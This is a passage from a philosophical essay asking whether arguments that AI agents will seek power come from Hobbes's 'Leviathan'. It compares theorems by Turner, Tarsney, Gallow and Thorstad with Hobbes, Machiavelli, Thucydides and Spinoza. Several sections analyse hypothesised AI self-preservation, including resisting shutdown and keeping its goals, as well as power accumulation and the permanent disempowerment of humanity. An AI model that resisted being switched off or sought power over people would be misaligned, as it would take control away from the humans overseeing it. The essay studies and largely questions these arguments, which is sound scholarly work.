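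Searching for names can also miss a relevant writer or turn up an irrelevant one. Bostrom's paper discusses Hume but cites modern articles about his theory rather than his own works, so someone who checked only the cited authors would miss him. Hannah Arendt appears in the text, but not for her ideas. Bostrom uses her and the comedian Benny Hill as an example of two people whose personalities seem as different as possible, and argues that their minds would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds.

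Bostrom's silence about Hobbes is a little more informative than most writers', because he was willing to compare his other thesis with a classic philosopher's view. He also had an obvious opportunity to mention Hobbes when he discussed resources. He asked why people gather far more than they need to live, and answered, without giving a source, that much of it is for "status, mates, friends and influence". Hobbes had counted riches, friends and reputation as forms of power. Bostrom went on to argue that a superintelligence with no competitors would have reasons of its own to keep accumulating.

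Books have more room for history than papers do, so a long work such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) may well contain a passing mention of Hobbes. That would support the claim of a common origin only if Hobbes were presented as a source of the reasoning. An epigraph or a colourful comparison would show only that the author knew a famous sentence.

### How "power" became the general term

Tarsney observes that power plays little explicit role in the papers of 2008 and 2012, and this is true of Bostrom's. Bostrom did not include power among his five convergent values. He used the word to describe what superintelligent agents might be like or might end up with, writing that they could be extremely powerful and warning in his last sentence that they might turn their intelligence into extreme levels of power and influence.

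Turner and colleagues made power the central idea in a paper they first posted in December 2019 and later revised. They attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom the hypothesis that intelligent agents "tend to seek power", although Omohundro wrote in his abstract about resources and self-protection. They noted that philosophers have defined power in many ways, and chose a definition they could express mathematically, on which "power is the ability to achieve a range of goals". Money gives its owner power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and someone in chains has little power because most goals are out of reach.

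This definition is close to Hobbes's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", but Turner and colleagues cited Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology*, a philosophical study published in 2019. If Sattarov drew on Hobbes, the definition would come indirectly from Hobbes, but the argument about power-seeking AI would not, because Omohundro had made it more than ten years before Sattarov's book came out. The definition also supplies only the argument that power is useful, since it doesn't mention other people taking one's power away.

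AI researchers already had another measure, "empowerment", from information theory. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will observe a set number of steps later. In a simple world without chance, it depends only on how many different observations the agent can bring about. A robot that can bring about eight has an empowerment of three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can distinguish eight possibilities. Turner and colleagues rejected this measure partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look. A researcher could arrive at a concept much like Hobbes's power from information theory, without reading any political philosophy.

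The new term spread quickly. Joseph Carlsmith put it in the title of his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Thorstad sets out the report's argument in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, there will be strong incentives to do so, and it will be much harder to build ones with the right goals than ones that merely look attractive to use. Some of the badly aligned agents will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss will be a catastrophe. Power-seeking had been one possible description of Omohundro's drives, but in Carlsmith's report it was a named step in the argument. In June 2022 the term appeared in another title, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which repeats some of Turner and colleagues' results.

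In 2025, Tarsney treated power as a category that covers most of the earlier list of convergent goals. Survival gives an agent at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better thinking add to that power. He suggested that one could argue that every plausible convergent goal is a form of power or contributes to it, though he did not argue for this himself.

Some writers still use the older vocabulary. Thorstad quotes a 2024 survey in which Adam Bales and colleagues define instrumental convergence in terms of "resource-acquiring, self-improving and shutdown-resisting subgoals", without the word "power". He also remarks that few versions of the argument discuss at any length what power means. Hobbes devoted a chapter of *Leviathan* to power, with a definition and a long list of examples. Writers on AI could have used that chapter if they had started from the book,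 but they adopted the word first and began to examine it closely only later.

This order of events is evidence against the idea that the argument came directly from Hobbes's sentence. If the founding writers had worked from that sentence, they would probably have used the word "power" from the start, since it is the sentence's main word. Instead, "power" became central about twelve years after Omohundro's paper, when other researchers wanted one concept to cover several goals. This doesn't rule out a direct link, because the founding writers could have borrowed Hobbes's argument and changed its key word.

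### A Hobbesian experiment with learning agents

Hobbes is central to *Escaping the State of Nature*, William Long's undergraduate thesis in computer science and government at Harvard. Long wanted to get several learning agents to cooperate when each could gain in the short run by acting selfishly. He thought Hobbes's solution for people might also work for the agents.

Long tested this with what he called the Civilization Game. Four agents start in the corners of a four-by-four grid and take turns moving one square. An agent claims the squares it has occupied, and each turn it earns a point for every square it holds, which represents farming. If it moves onto another agent's land, it gains 10 points and the other agent loses 25. An invasion therefore immediately benefits the invader but lowers the two agents' combined score by 15 points, not counting the effects of any change in who owns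 the land.

The agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how much each action will be worth in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward. An ordinary Q-learner treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment, although they are also learning and changing their behaviour. Long gave a second group of agents three additional mechanisms drawn from his reading of Hobbes.

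Whenever one agent in this group learned from a move, all the others adjusted their estimates as if they had made the same move from the same position. Long meant this to reduce distrust. The agents also voted regularly on whether to "defer" to a sovereign. If more than half agreed, all of them had to stay where they were and farm until the next vote. After a successful vote, the sovereign gave every agent a bonus of 15 points in the main experiment. After a failed vote, the agents that had voted to defer lost 10 points, because Hobbes thought that people who disarm alone make themselves prey.

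Long ran the game three times for 250,000 steps. The ordinary learners improved slowly and unevenly, and their combined score rose above zero only a few times. The Hobbesian learners quickly reached a high score and kept it. They learned to vote for the sovereign regularly, and their invasions fell to about zero.

The comparison was less fair than it looks because Long did not let ordinary learners update their estimates when they received the bonus for voting for the sovereign. They could also vote and collect it, but they could not learn from one of the main rewards for cooperating. Long tested the three mechanisms only together, so the results don't show which ones mattered. He recommended testing them separately.

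The experiment also leaves out how people with no common power can create one by agreement, one of the hardest problems in *Leviathan*. In Long's game, the rules bind the minority as soon as the majority votes, and nobody can disobey. The sovereign is part of the program and has no interests of its own. Long suggested that a later version could make the sovereign a separate agent, which would test Hobbes better because the others would have to accept its decisions.

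Long also paired cooperative and uncooperative agents to find out what kind of dilemma he had built. In about two thirds of 15 runs it was a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each may settle for a hare because he doesn't trust the other to help. In the remaining runs, an agent could also gain by exploiting a partner who cooperated. In the one run for which Long gave full figures, two cooperative agents scored 0.459 each on his scale and two uncooperative agents scored 0.455, a difference of less than one per cent.

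More importantly for the question of origin, Long's game does not reproduce the desire of power after power. An agent has a reason to want more land, because land brings in points. But holding more land doesn't make the agent harder to invade, and it gives the others more squares to step onto. In the example of Anna and Ben, each neighbour gathers more power to protect what they already have. An agent in the game can't do this, so it has no reason to expand for safety.

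### Three uses of Hobbes

Long's thesis uses Hobbes as a theorist of reasoning, of the state of nature, and of the endless pursuit of power. These uses are easy to confuse, and separating them helps in judging any writer on AI who mentions Hobbes.

Hobbes's view of reasoning as adding and subtracting naturally appeals to people who work with computers. Long quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) that Hobbes was "prophetically launching Artificial Intelligence". Even if Haugeland was right, Hobbes's view of reasoning anticipates only the idea that machines can think. It doesn't imply that they will seek power, since a pocket calculator can add and subtract without trying to acquire anything.

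The state of nature models what happens when several agents of similar strength have no one to enforce their agreements. According to Long, Hobbes's claim about equality suits AI particularly well, since many agents can run the same code. But a researcher can use this model to study cooperation without believing that agents with almost any goal will seek power. The model also differs from the situation that worries many writers on AI risk. Bostrom, for instance, focused especially on a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which is the opposite of Hobbes's rough equality. An appeal to the state of nature would support the common-origin claim only if the writer also used the distrust among its agents to explain why AI agents keep gathering power.

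Hobbes's sentence about the endless pursuit of power bears directly on the claim that AI systems will seek power, but Long quotes it only once. He explains it by the importance of being able to satisfy desires. This is the usefulness argument, and it leaves out insecurity, the reason Hobbes himself gave. Long then compares people with computers as physical machines. He does not use the sentence to predict that AI systems will seek power, and he cites neither Omohundro nor Bostrom. He uses *Leviathan* as a source for a way to make artificial agents cooperate.

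## Whether the formal arguments about AI repeat Hobbes's reasoning

Long's learning agents had a reason to hold more land, but that reason was not safety. The best-known theorems about power-seeking AI also leave out the agent's own safety as a reason to seek power. They describe a single agent and show, under stated assumptions, that more power helps with most goals, which is close to Hobbes's usefulness argument. His security argument depends on the presence of other agents who could take the power away, and it is much harder to find in the formal work.

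### An earlier theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The rewards represent the agent's goal. The researchers measured a state's power by the reward a perfect planner could go on to collect from there, averaged over a range of possible goals.

They then shuffled the rewards among the states. Suppose a crossroads offers copies of all the options of a cul-de-sac, plus others. Whatever the initial rewards, the crossroads has more power than the cul-de-sac in at least as many shufflings as it has less. They treated being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to avoid it in most shufflings. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can do nothing more, while one who stays alive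 can still reach thousands of other positions, so staying alive is best under most scoring rules, including ones very different from the game's own.

"Most" here means most shufflings, so it is not an estimate of how many of the AI systems that people build will resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues also warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

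### A random agent and its lotteries

Tarsney wanted a more general result that does not depend on rewards collected step by step. His agent moves through a decision tree, which has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the list of these probabilities a lottery. For example, a traveller who plans to drive to the airport, and to take the train if the car won't start, might have a 95 per cent chance of catching her flight and a 5 per cent chance of missing it. Her power is the set of lotteries she could get from all her possible plans.

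The agent scores each outcome with a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney gives it a random set of scores, on three conditions:

- Swapping the scores of any two outcomes must not make the set more or less likely, so no outcome has a head start.
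- Every region of possible scores must have some chance of coming up.
- The probability that the agent cares equally about everything must be zero, because such an agent would have no goals at all.

He calls an agent of this kind a random agent, and adds that it picks at random between options it likes equally.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Each applies to a ranking of options, such as a ranking by power, and concerns a random agent's choice between two options, one ranked higher than the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing the scores that meets the three conditions.

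Since power is a set of lotteries, having more power means having a larger set. Sets can be larger in different ways, and Tarsney proves a result for each of four of these ways.

| How the more powerful option compares with the other | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority: all the other's lotteries lie inside its set, away from the edge | Absolute |
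| Permuted inclusion: the same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: the same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Interiority is the least familiar of these. Suppose three projects compete for a grant, and an official can give each of them any chance between 30 and 40 per cent, as long as the chances add up to 100. A promotion would widen that range to between 20 and 50 per cent. She could then give whichever project she favours a better chance, so she wants the promotion unless she doesn't care who wins. With inclusion, by contrast, the agent may have no use for the extra lottery, which is why convergence is strict but not absolute.

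Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the extra options may attract only agents who would have made the same choice without them. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 a chance of 1/2, outcome 2 a chance of 1/3 and outcome 3 a chance of 1/6. Going down offers a lottery with the first two chances swapped, and a second lottery that raises the chance of outcome 2 to 2/3. Going down therefore gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down, with or without the second lottery. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra power doesn't make an agent more likely to go down.

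### Two choices of café

A simpler case shows where the numbers come from. A diner chooses between two free cafés, one serving only soup and the other serving soup or fish. We know nothing about the diner's tastes, except that no two dishes are exactly as good as each other. Half the time the diner prefers fish and goes to the café with the wider menu. The other half of the time the diner prefers soup, which both cafés serve, and tosses a coin. The diner therefore picks the wider menu 1/2 + 1/4 of the time, or three times in four. The wider menu has this advantage because it includes everything on the narrower one.

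Now suppose the second café serves fish or pie but no soup. Each of the three dishes is equally likely to be the favourite, so the diner goes there two times in three. This is a case of permuted inclusion because relabelling soup as fish puts the first café's menu inside the second's. Permuted inclusion guarantees only that the diner is at least as likely to choose the wider menu as the narrower one, though here the wider menu is more likely.

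In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example with the same structure. An AI agent can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, it is in the same position as the diner choosing between "soup" and "soup or fish". But it may also care about whether its desires have changed. Getting *a* with old desires and getting *a* with new ones are then different outcomes, which makes three outcomes in total. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it keeps its desires is two in three. Gallow thinks the more detailed description suits real decisions better, because real agents can care about how they reach a result.

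The difference matters once agents must give something up to gain power. If the café with soup and fish charges a tiny entry fee, diners who prefer soup stop choosing at random and go elsewhere, so its share falls from three quarters to about a half. The café with fish and pie would lose almost nobody by charging the same fee. In the first case, then, some of the agents who choose power gain nothing from it and would give it up to avoid a tiny loss.

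Each extra option also brings a smaller gain. Suppose that each dish's utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best of *n* dishes then has an average utility of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one dish and 2/3 for two. A second dish adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12, and a tenth adds only 1/110. A diner who has to walk a little further for each extra dish will soon stop walking. Hobbes's usefulness argument has the same limit, since it gives a reason to want some power but not to want more for ever.

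An AI agent might still want more forever if its final goal has no limit. Gallow contrasts an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible with one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as it can. More computers would always help the first agent, but stopping to collect them would delay the second. The first agent resembles people on the reading of Hobbes that treats them as insatiable by nature. Its endless pursuit comes from its goal and does not require the insecurity that drives moderate people to seek more power in *Leviathan*.

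### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking that compares every possible pair of options, by power or by anything else, can be convergent even in a modest sense. His proof compares two kinds of power, which he calls a shield and a spear. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. A spear lets it raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

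An agent that is happy with three outcomes and hates the fourth takes the shield, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for the spear. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest takes the spear, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which choice is more likely without knowing whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

Hobbes's characters differ in a similar way. The people in chapter 13 who would be glad to live within modest bounds mainly need a shield, because many kinds of life would suit them as long as nobody kills them. Someone who cares only about being foremost needs a spear. Hobbes could still say that both will seek power, because he thought that defence is not enough in the state of nature and even moderate people have to attack. But that depends on what weapons people have and how their neighbours behave, and Tarsney's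 definition of power does not imply it.

Tarsney finds one important exception to the problem of ranking. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser can do better than to have it. Power that comes close is nearly as attractive. An AI system with a good chance of getting such power might therefore give up a lot and take large risks for it, unless its prospects are already very good. But in a world like ours, where many agents hold power and seeking more is dangerous, Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do. Pursuing power can also require an agent to give up things it values, such as a quiet private life.

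Hobbes's argument depends on people being roughly equal. The formal results predict least under that condition and are most informative about an agent that might soon have no equals.

### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

Gallow objects that one can define "power" so that its usefulness is a tautology, for example as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, as long as having them has no drawbacks, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will acquire either.

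Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative. An agent will take some risk to get power in the sense of interiority, and it may do so for power in the sense of inclusion. If the official with the grant thinks that two of the projects are worthless, promotion raises her expected utility from 0.4 to 0.5. She would therefore seek promotion as long as the risk that her bid fails and the grant goes to a worthless project is below one in five. He also argues that familiar instrumental goals are forms of power by his definition. For example, an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it, so learning never shrinks its set of lotteries.

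The point about information is the better reply. If one option is strictly better than another, some small enough risk is always worth taking to get it, so the agent's willingness to take a risk adds little. The claim that information or survival enlarges what an agent can do is about information and survival, and it could be false. The definitions also differ. Gallow's example makes power relative to an agent's ends, so we can't tell what counts as power until we know what the agent wants, whereas Tarsney's sets of lotteries don't depend on what the agent wants.

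Turner and colleagues had already shown that their theorem is not a tautology. In their counterexample, one route leads to three possible destinations, and a more direct route leads to two of the three. With random rewards, the best of three destinations is worth 3/4 on average and the better of two is worth 2/3, so the longer route gives more power. But two times in three, the best destination is one that the direct route reaches sooner, so the route with less power is better for most goals.

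The objection applies more strongly to Hobbes's definition in chapter 10 than to either of these, because he defines power as a means to some good. A birthday candle would count as power because it is a present means to a lit cake. Hobbes did not require a means to serve many ends, although most of his examples do.

That objection makes the first step of Hobbes's usefulness argument uninformative, but it does not affect the rest of that argument or his security argument. Whether riches, friends and reputation are good means is a question of fact, and Hobbes treated it as one when he wrote that riches expose an ungenerous owner to envy. His claim that people cannot keep what they have without acquiring more is not part of the definition either, since it could be false in a safe country.

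### What would help and what agents will do

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom combined. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly writes that becoming a billionaire would help him, but he values the money less than the time it would take to earn, even ignoring the risk of failure.

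The argument for an AI catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals so far that humanity would permanently lose its power if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which can seek power without wiping out all their competitors, if only because they give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

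Tarsney's theorems concern what an agent chooses, so they cover more than Goal Realization. But inclusion and interiority apply only when the more powerful option takes nothing away, and he accepts that most real choices involve giving something up. The permuted versions allow for such losses, but permuted inclusion shows only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less, and permuted interiority shows only that it is more likely to choose more power. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires knowing how much it cares about what it would lose.

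In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier step, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. He examines several accounts of promotion, including the natural one that an act promotes a goal by making it more probable, and argues that none of them supports the argument's conclusion about danger.

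Thorstad also doubts that we can predict what a real system will do by counting possible goals. He imagines replacing the switched-off state in the earlier theorem with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best for most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards, so designers could make agents safe by offering it to them. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand ways is not much better than being switched off, the number of states an option leads to is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

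Hobbes's theory does not have this problem, because he did not measure power by counting options. Someone in Dreamland has many things to do but cannot defend himself against whoever runs the place, so Hobbes would see him as having little power.

Another of Thorstad's examples concerns the shuffling of values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make it any more likely. Similarly, an AI system's values depend on its training and are not drawn at random from all possible values.

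Tarsney largely concedes this. He says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. He also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power, but thinks a liking for power is equally likely if we know nothing about the agent's preferences. He points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. That is reasonable, but his theorems don't supply the 50 per cent figure, which has to come from evidence about how people train AI systems.

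Hobbes claimed to describe an inclination of all mankind, so he faced the same gap between what would help people and what they do. The usefulness argument alone would not justify his claim, because a farmer may have plenty of uses for his neighbour's field and still leave it alone out of decency. The security argument adds that if his neighbour may attack at any time, the farmer has to weigh his decency against his own life rather than the value of an extra field. Thorstad would also find it harder to refrain from robbing a bank if robbing it were the only way to survive the winter.

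This makes Hobbes's argument stronger at the point where the formal AI argument is weakest. But his argument depends on further premises about rivals, defence and government, and an AI argument would need similar premises to be as strong there.

### Adding rivals to the mathematics

The informal AI argument contains part of what is missing. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom wrote that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to eliminate "potential threats to itself and its goal system". Humans who might switch the agent off are such threats. Turner and colleagues likewise conjectured that agents which put enough weight on the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents around them. But they added that nobody yet understood formally whether or when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

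A decision tree with one agent can include danger from other people. Anna's tree, for example, could include a 30 per cent chance that Ben attacks, and a higher chance if she arms herself. The tree would then show that arming is risky, but the probabilities would be assumptions. Hobbes explained why someone in Ben's position attacks. Ben fears Anna, who is arming because she fears him. To derive this, the model has to include Ben's own choices and fears.

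Tarsney points out that power in his sense need not be rivalrous. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that if any of them suggested a topping, the rest would agree. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power depends on another's lack of it only when people want different things and won't give way. Hobbes's definition in *Leviathan* also allows for non-rivalrous power. By his definition in *The Elements of Law*, the friends would have no power, because their equal abilities to choose would cancel out.

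*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) does prove a result about several agents. It is by Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, who was also first author on the earlier theorem. It defines a player's power as the best result the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, if the other players kept to their present strategies. In constant-sum games, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so whatever one gains the others lose. The players' powers in such games add up to at least that total, and equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

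For example, suppose Anna hides a pound coin in one hand. Ben wins it if he picks that hand, and Anna keeps it if he doesn't. If Anna always uses her right hand and Ben always picks the left, Anna wins the pound for as long as Ben keeps picking the left. Ben could win it instead by switching to the right. Each has a power of 1, so their powers add up to 2, although there is only one pound. If both choose at random, neither can do better than an even chance of winning, so each has a power of 1/2 and the sum is 1. As Stavrianos explains it, players who stop making mistakes take away their opponents' power to exploit them.

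This theorem includes rivals, and it makes precise the idea that power becomes scarce among capable opponents. But it still falls well short of Hobbes's security argument, because the players choose once and at the same time, so nobody gathers power now to be safe later or strikes first. Anna and Ben each raced to gather more units of power in response to the other's last move, but at the equilibrium of the guessing game, neither player has any reason to change what they are doing.

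The assumption of constant-sum rewards is also harsher than anything in *Leviathan*. In a constant-sum game the players have no common interest, so a treaty could never benefit them all, whereas Hobbes's case for a sovereign depends on nearly everyone gaining from peace. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes constant-sum games as one extreme and games in which all players receive the same rewards as the other. It reports a partial result that power is not scarce when rewards are identical. Hobbes's state of nature lies between these extremes, and for such cases the post offers only a hypothesis about how the scarcity of power depends on the extent to which the players' goals agree.

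None of these results repeats Hobbes's security argument. A theorem that did would need players with partly shared interests who can gather power over time, cannot trust each other, and cannot protect themselves by defence alone. It would then have to show that even players who want only moderate power keep seeking more.

### Survival as a means and the fear of death

Self-preservation has different roles in Hobbes and in the AI argument, although it looks like the closest similarity between them. Tarsney derives the value of survival from power. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains open to it. If it survives, it could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney describes the claim that survival includes everything death offers as an idealisation, and it does depend on the agent being able to do nothing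 at all, without penalty.

On this account, an agent has no reason to survive once survival stops serving its goal. Gallow gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself. A more ordinary example is a robot whose only goal is to get a parcel delivered. If it knows that another robot would deliver the parcel just as quickly, it has no reason to resist being switched off.

A preference for having more choices is different from a preference for staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible plans than stopping, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play the first round than to stop. The example assumes that the agent might care which round it stops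 in. Few people would, but the example still shows that the two preferences can conflict.

Hobbes started from the fear of death and did not derive it from other goals. In *De Cive* he called death the chief of natural evils and wrote that people avoid it by a natural impulse, as a stone falls downwards. He held that subjects may resist anyone who tries to kill them, so a condemned man does no wrong by fighting the hangman, even if he has nothing left to accomplish. The parcel robot would have no reason to resist once it had nothing left to accomplish.

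Hobbes also had an instrumental reason for valuing life, because he saw felicity as a progress from one desire to the next, which requires staying alive. He did not think the fear of death always outweighs other motives. In chapter 15 he observed that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. But he thought the fear was common enough for a government to rely on.

A sovereign's threat of punishment works on people because each of them has a life to lose, whatever else they want. The same threat would restrain an AI agent only if being destroyed would prevent it from achieving its goal. If a copy would carry on the work, the original might lose nothing it cares about by being destroyed.

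## Other sources and possible routes from Hobbes

Much of the argument about power is older than Hobbes, although the claim of a common origin assumes that it started with him, or at least that later writers depended on his version. Greek and Italian authors whom Hobbes could read had already argued that people go on acquiring because their desires have no limit, or because they cannot otherwise keep what they have. Horkheimer and the AI writers also had other sources, some of which explain their ideas better than Hobbes does.

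### Earlier versions of the argument

The security argument appears almost complete in a speech that Hobbes translated. In Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian general Alcibiades urges his city to invade Sicily in 415 BC. He denies that the Athenians can choose the size of their empire or, in Hobbes's English, "be our own carvers how much we will have subject to us". He says they must try to conquer the cities outside it, because otherwise "we fall in danger of being subjected unto them". He adds that people do not wait for a growing power to attack them, but "anticipate him, that he invade not at all". Hobbes also used the word "anticipate" in *Leviathan*.

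In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys say that fear, honour and profit led them to build their empire. They also say that giving it up was "no longer a safe course", because some allies had revolted and Sparta had become suspicious. Anna has the same problem when she considers disarming before Ben. The envoys list profit last and do not argue that power serves whatever one may want, so Thucydides supplies the security argument but only a hint of the usefulness argument.

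Alcibiades also claims that a state will, "if it rest, wear out of itself". Hobbes did not adopt this idea, although Arendt later read something like it into him. He did not admire Alcibiades' policy either. The Sicilian expedition ended in disaster, and in the essay he printed with his translation, Hobbes blamed the leaders who had flattered the Athenians into ruinous ventures. So he knew of a case in which seeking power for safety destroyed the people who sought it, long before he argued in *Leviathan* that this would happen to everyone.

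Di Leo Razuk (2025) points out in *Influencia tucídea en la antropología hobbesiana* that Hobbes never cites Thucydides in his political theory, but some passages are very close. Thucydides wrote that the earliest Greeks did not trade or plant because nobody knew when others might come and take everything. Hobbes gave nearly the same reason for the lack of farming and shipping in the state of nature. Another scholar, Hamilton, objects that Thucydides describes towns without walls rather than isolated individuals, and suggests Diodorus, Cicero, Horace and Lucretius as sources instead. Di Leo Razuk replies that Hobbes's individuals also cause trouble only when they live near one another.

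According to *Thomas Hobbes's Machiavellian moments* (2010), recent scholars have tended to treat Hobbes's translations as irrelevant to his theory, because he presented *Leviathan* as a work of geometrical reasoning. But geometrical reasoning can start from premises learned from history. Hobbes also lived among people who used the security argument in politics. In 1624 Francis Bacon, who employed him to translate some essays into Latin, cited Thucydides in favour of a preventive war against Spain. Even if Hobbes took the argument from the Greeks, his employers may have drawn his attention to it.

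Machiavelli's *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* comes closest to the wording of Hobbes's sentence. Machiavelli asked who does more harm in a republic, those who want to gain power or those who are afraid to lose it. He decided that those who have power cause trouble more often, because "the fear of losing it generates in them the same desires" as in people who have none. They do not feel secure in what they have "unless they acquire more from others". Hobbes's man likewise "cannot assure" what he has without acquiring more. Machiavelli added that the ambitious behaviour of those in power makes other people want it too, either for revenge or to get a share of the riches and honours.

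This is the security argument without the usefulness argument, and it differs from Hobbes's version in two ways. Machiavelli's nobles live in a republic with laws and magistrates, so the lack of a common power does not explain their fear. Machiavelli also thought that common people mostly want not to be dominated, whereas Hobbes attributed the desire for power to all mankind. Hobbes's handwritten catalogue of his patrons' library survives, but it can't establish what he took from the books he had access to.

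Aristotle gave a version of the usefulness argument in *Politics* and rejected it. He distinguished managing a household, which needs a limited amount of food and goods, from trading for money, which has no limit. Many people, he wrote, confuse the two and keep piling up coins. Because their desires are unlimited, "they also desire that the means of gratifying them should ...". He thought they were mistaken because they cared about living and not about living well. In every art, he argued, the end limits the means. For example, a doctor wants as much health as possible for a patient, but not as many bandages as possible.

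Aristotle mentions in passing that such people want at least not to lose their money, but he says nothing about rivals who might take it. Hobbes removed the limit Aristotle relied on, because if no final good would leave the mind at rest, nobody can say that a person has enough means to reach it.

Hobbes's originality therefore lies mainly in how he combined and supported these ideas. He joined the usefulness argument to the security argument, explained the danger by people's rough equality and the lack of a common power, and applied the result to everyone. A later text that contained this combination would be much better evidence of Hobbes's influence than one that contained a single part. If a text has only the security argument, Machiavelli is as good a candidate for the source, and Horkheimer discussed both men in the same 1930 book.

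### Spinoza's doctrine of striving

Spinoza (1632–1677) is the other early modern philosopher whose ideas resemble both critical theory and arguments about power-seeking AI. In *Ethics*, he argued that everything, so far as it depends on itself, "endeavours to persist in its own being". He tried to prove this from the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. If a thing contains nothing that could destroy it, he reasoned, it must resist whatever could. He concluded that this striving is the thing's essence and has no time limit, because any limit would have to come from within the thing.

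The proof does not depend on persistence being useful for something else, as in Hobbes's usefulness argument, or on a neighbour arming, as in his security argument. The step from "nothing in a thing would destroy it" to "the thing strives to continue" is also doubtful, since a stone on a table contains nothing that would move it but makes no obvious effort to stay there.

Spinoza agreed with Hobbes that we call things good because we desire them, rather than desiring them because they are good. Steinberg (2022) compares their accounts of motivation in detail in *Striving, Happiness, and the Good*. Both denied free will, and both treated a person's ends as appetites that cause action, whereas medieval philosophers had thought that goodness itself draws the will. Steinberg concludes that Hobbes probably had a strong influence on Spinoza, "an eager and astute reader" of his work.

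Hobbes and Spinoza differed about what underlies people's desires. On Steinberg's reading, Spinoza thought that every desire expresses a thing's striving to realise its essence, so he had to explain suicide as the work of hidden external causes. Hobbes did not need this explanation, because he accepted that people can act from love, glory or hope of salvation even when it means their death. Hobbes also treated power as a means to something else, whereas for Spinoza it is a thing's ability to act from its own nature, and striving for more of it is part of what the thing is.

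Horkheimer and Adorno chose a maxim of Spinoza's to represent Western civilisation, so he may have passed on Hobbes's account of desire to them, but not Hobbes's argument about rivals. The argument about power-seeking AI is further from Spinoza than from Hobbes. In that argument, survival is a means to an agent's goals, so an agent could have self-destruction as its only goal, which Spinoza thought impossible.

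### Horkheimer's other sources

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) offered an account of endless striving that does not depend on rivals. He held that the world is fundamentally a blind Will, which is never finally satisfied, and that the intellect developed to serve it. His philosophy therefore already contains both the restlessness and the reduction of reason to a tool.

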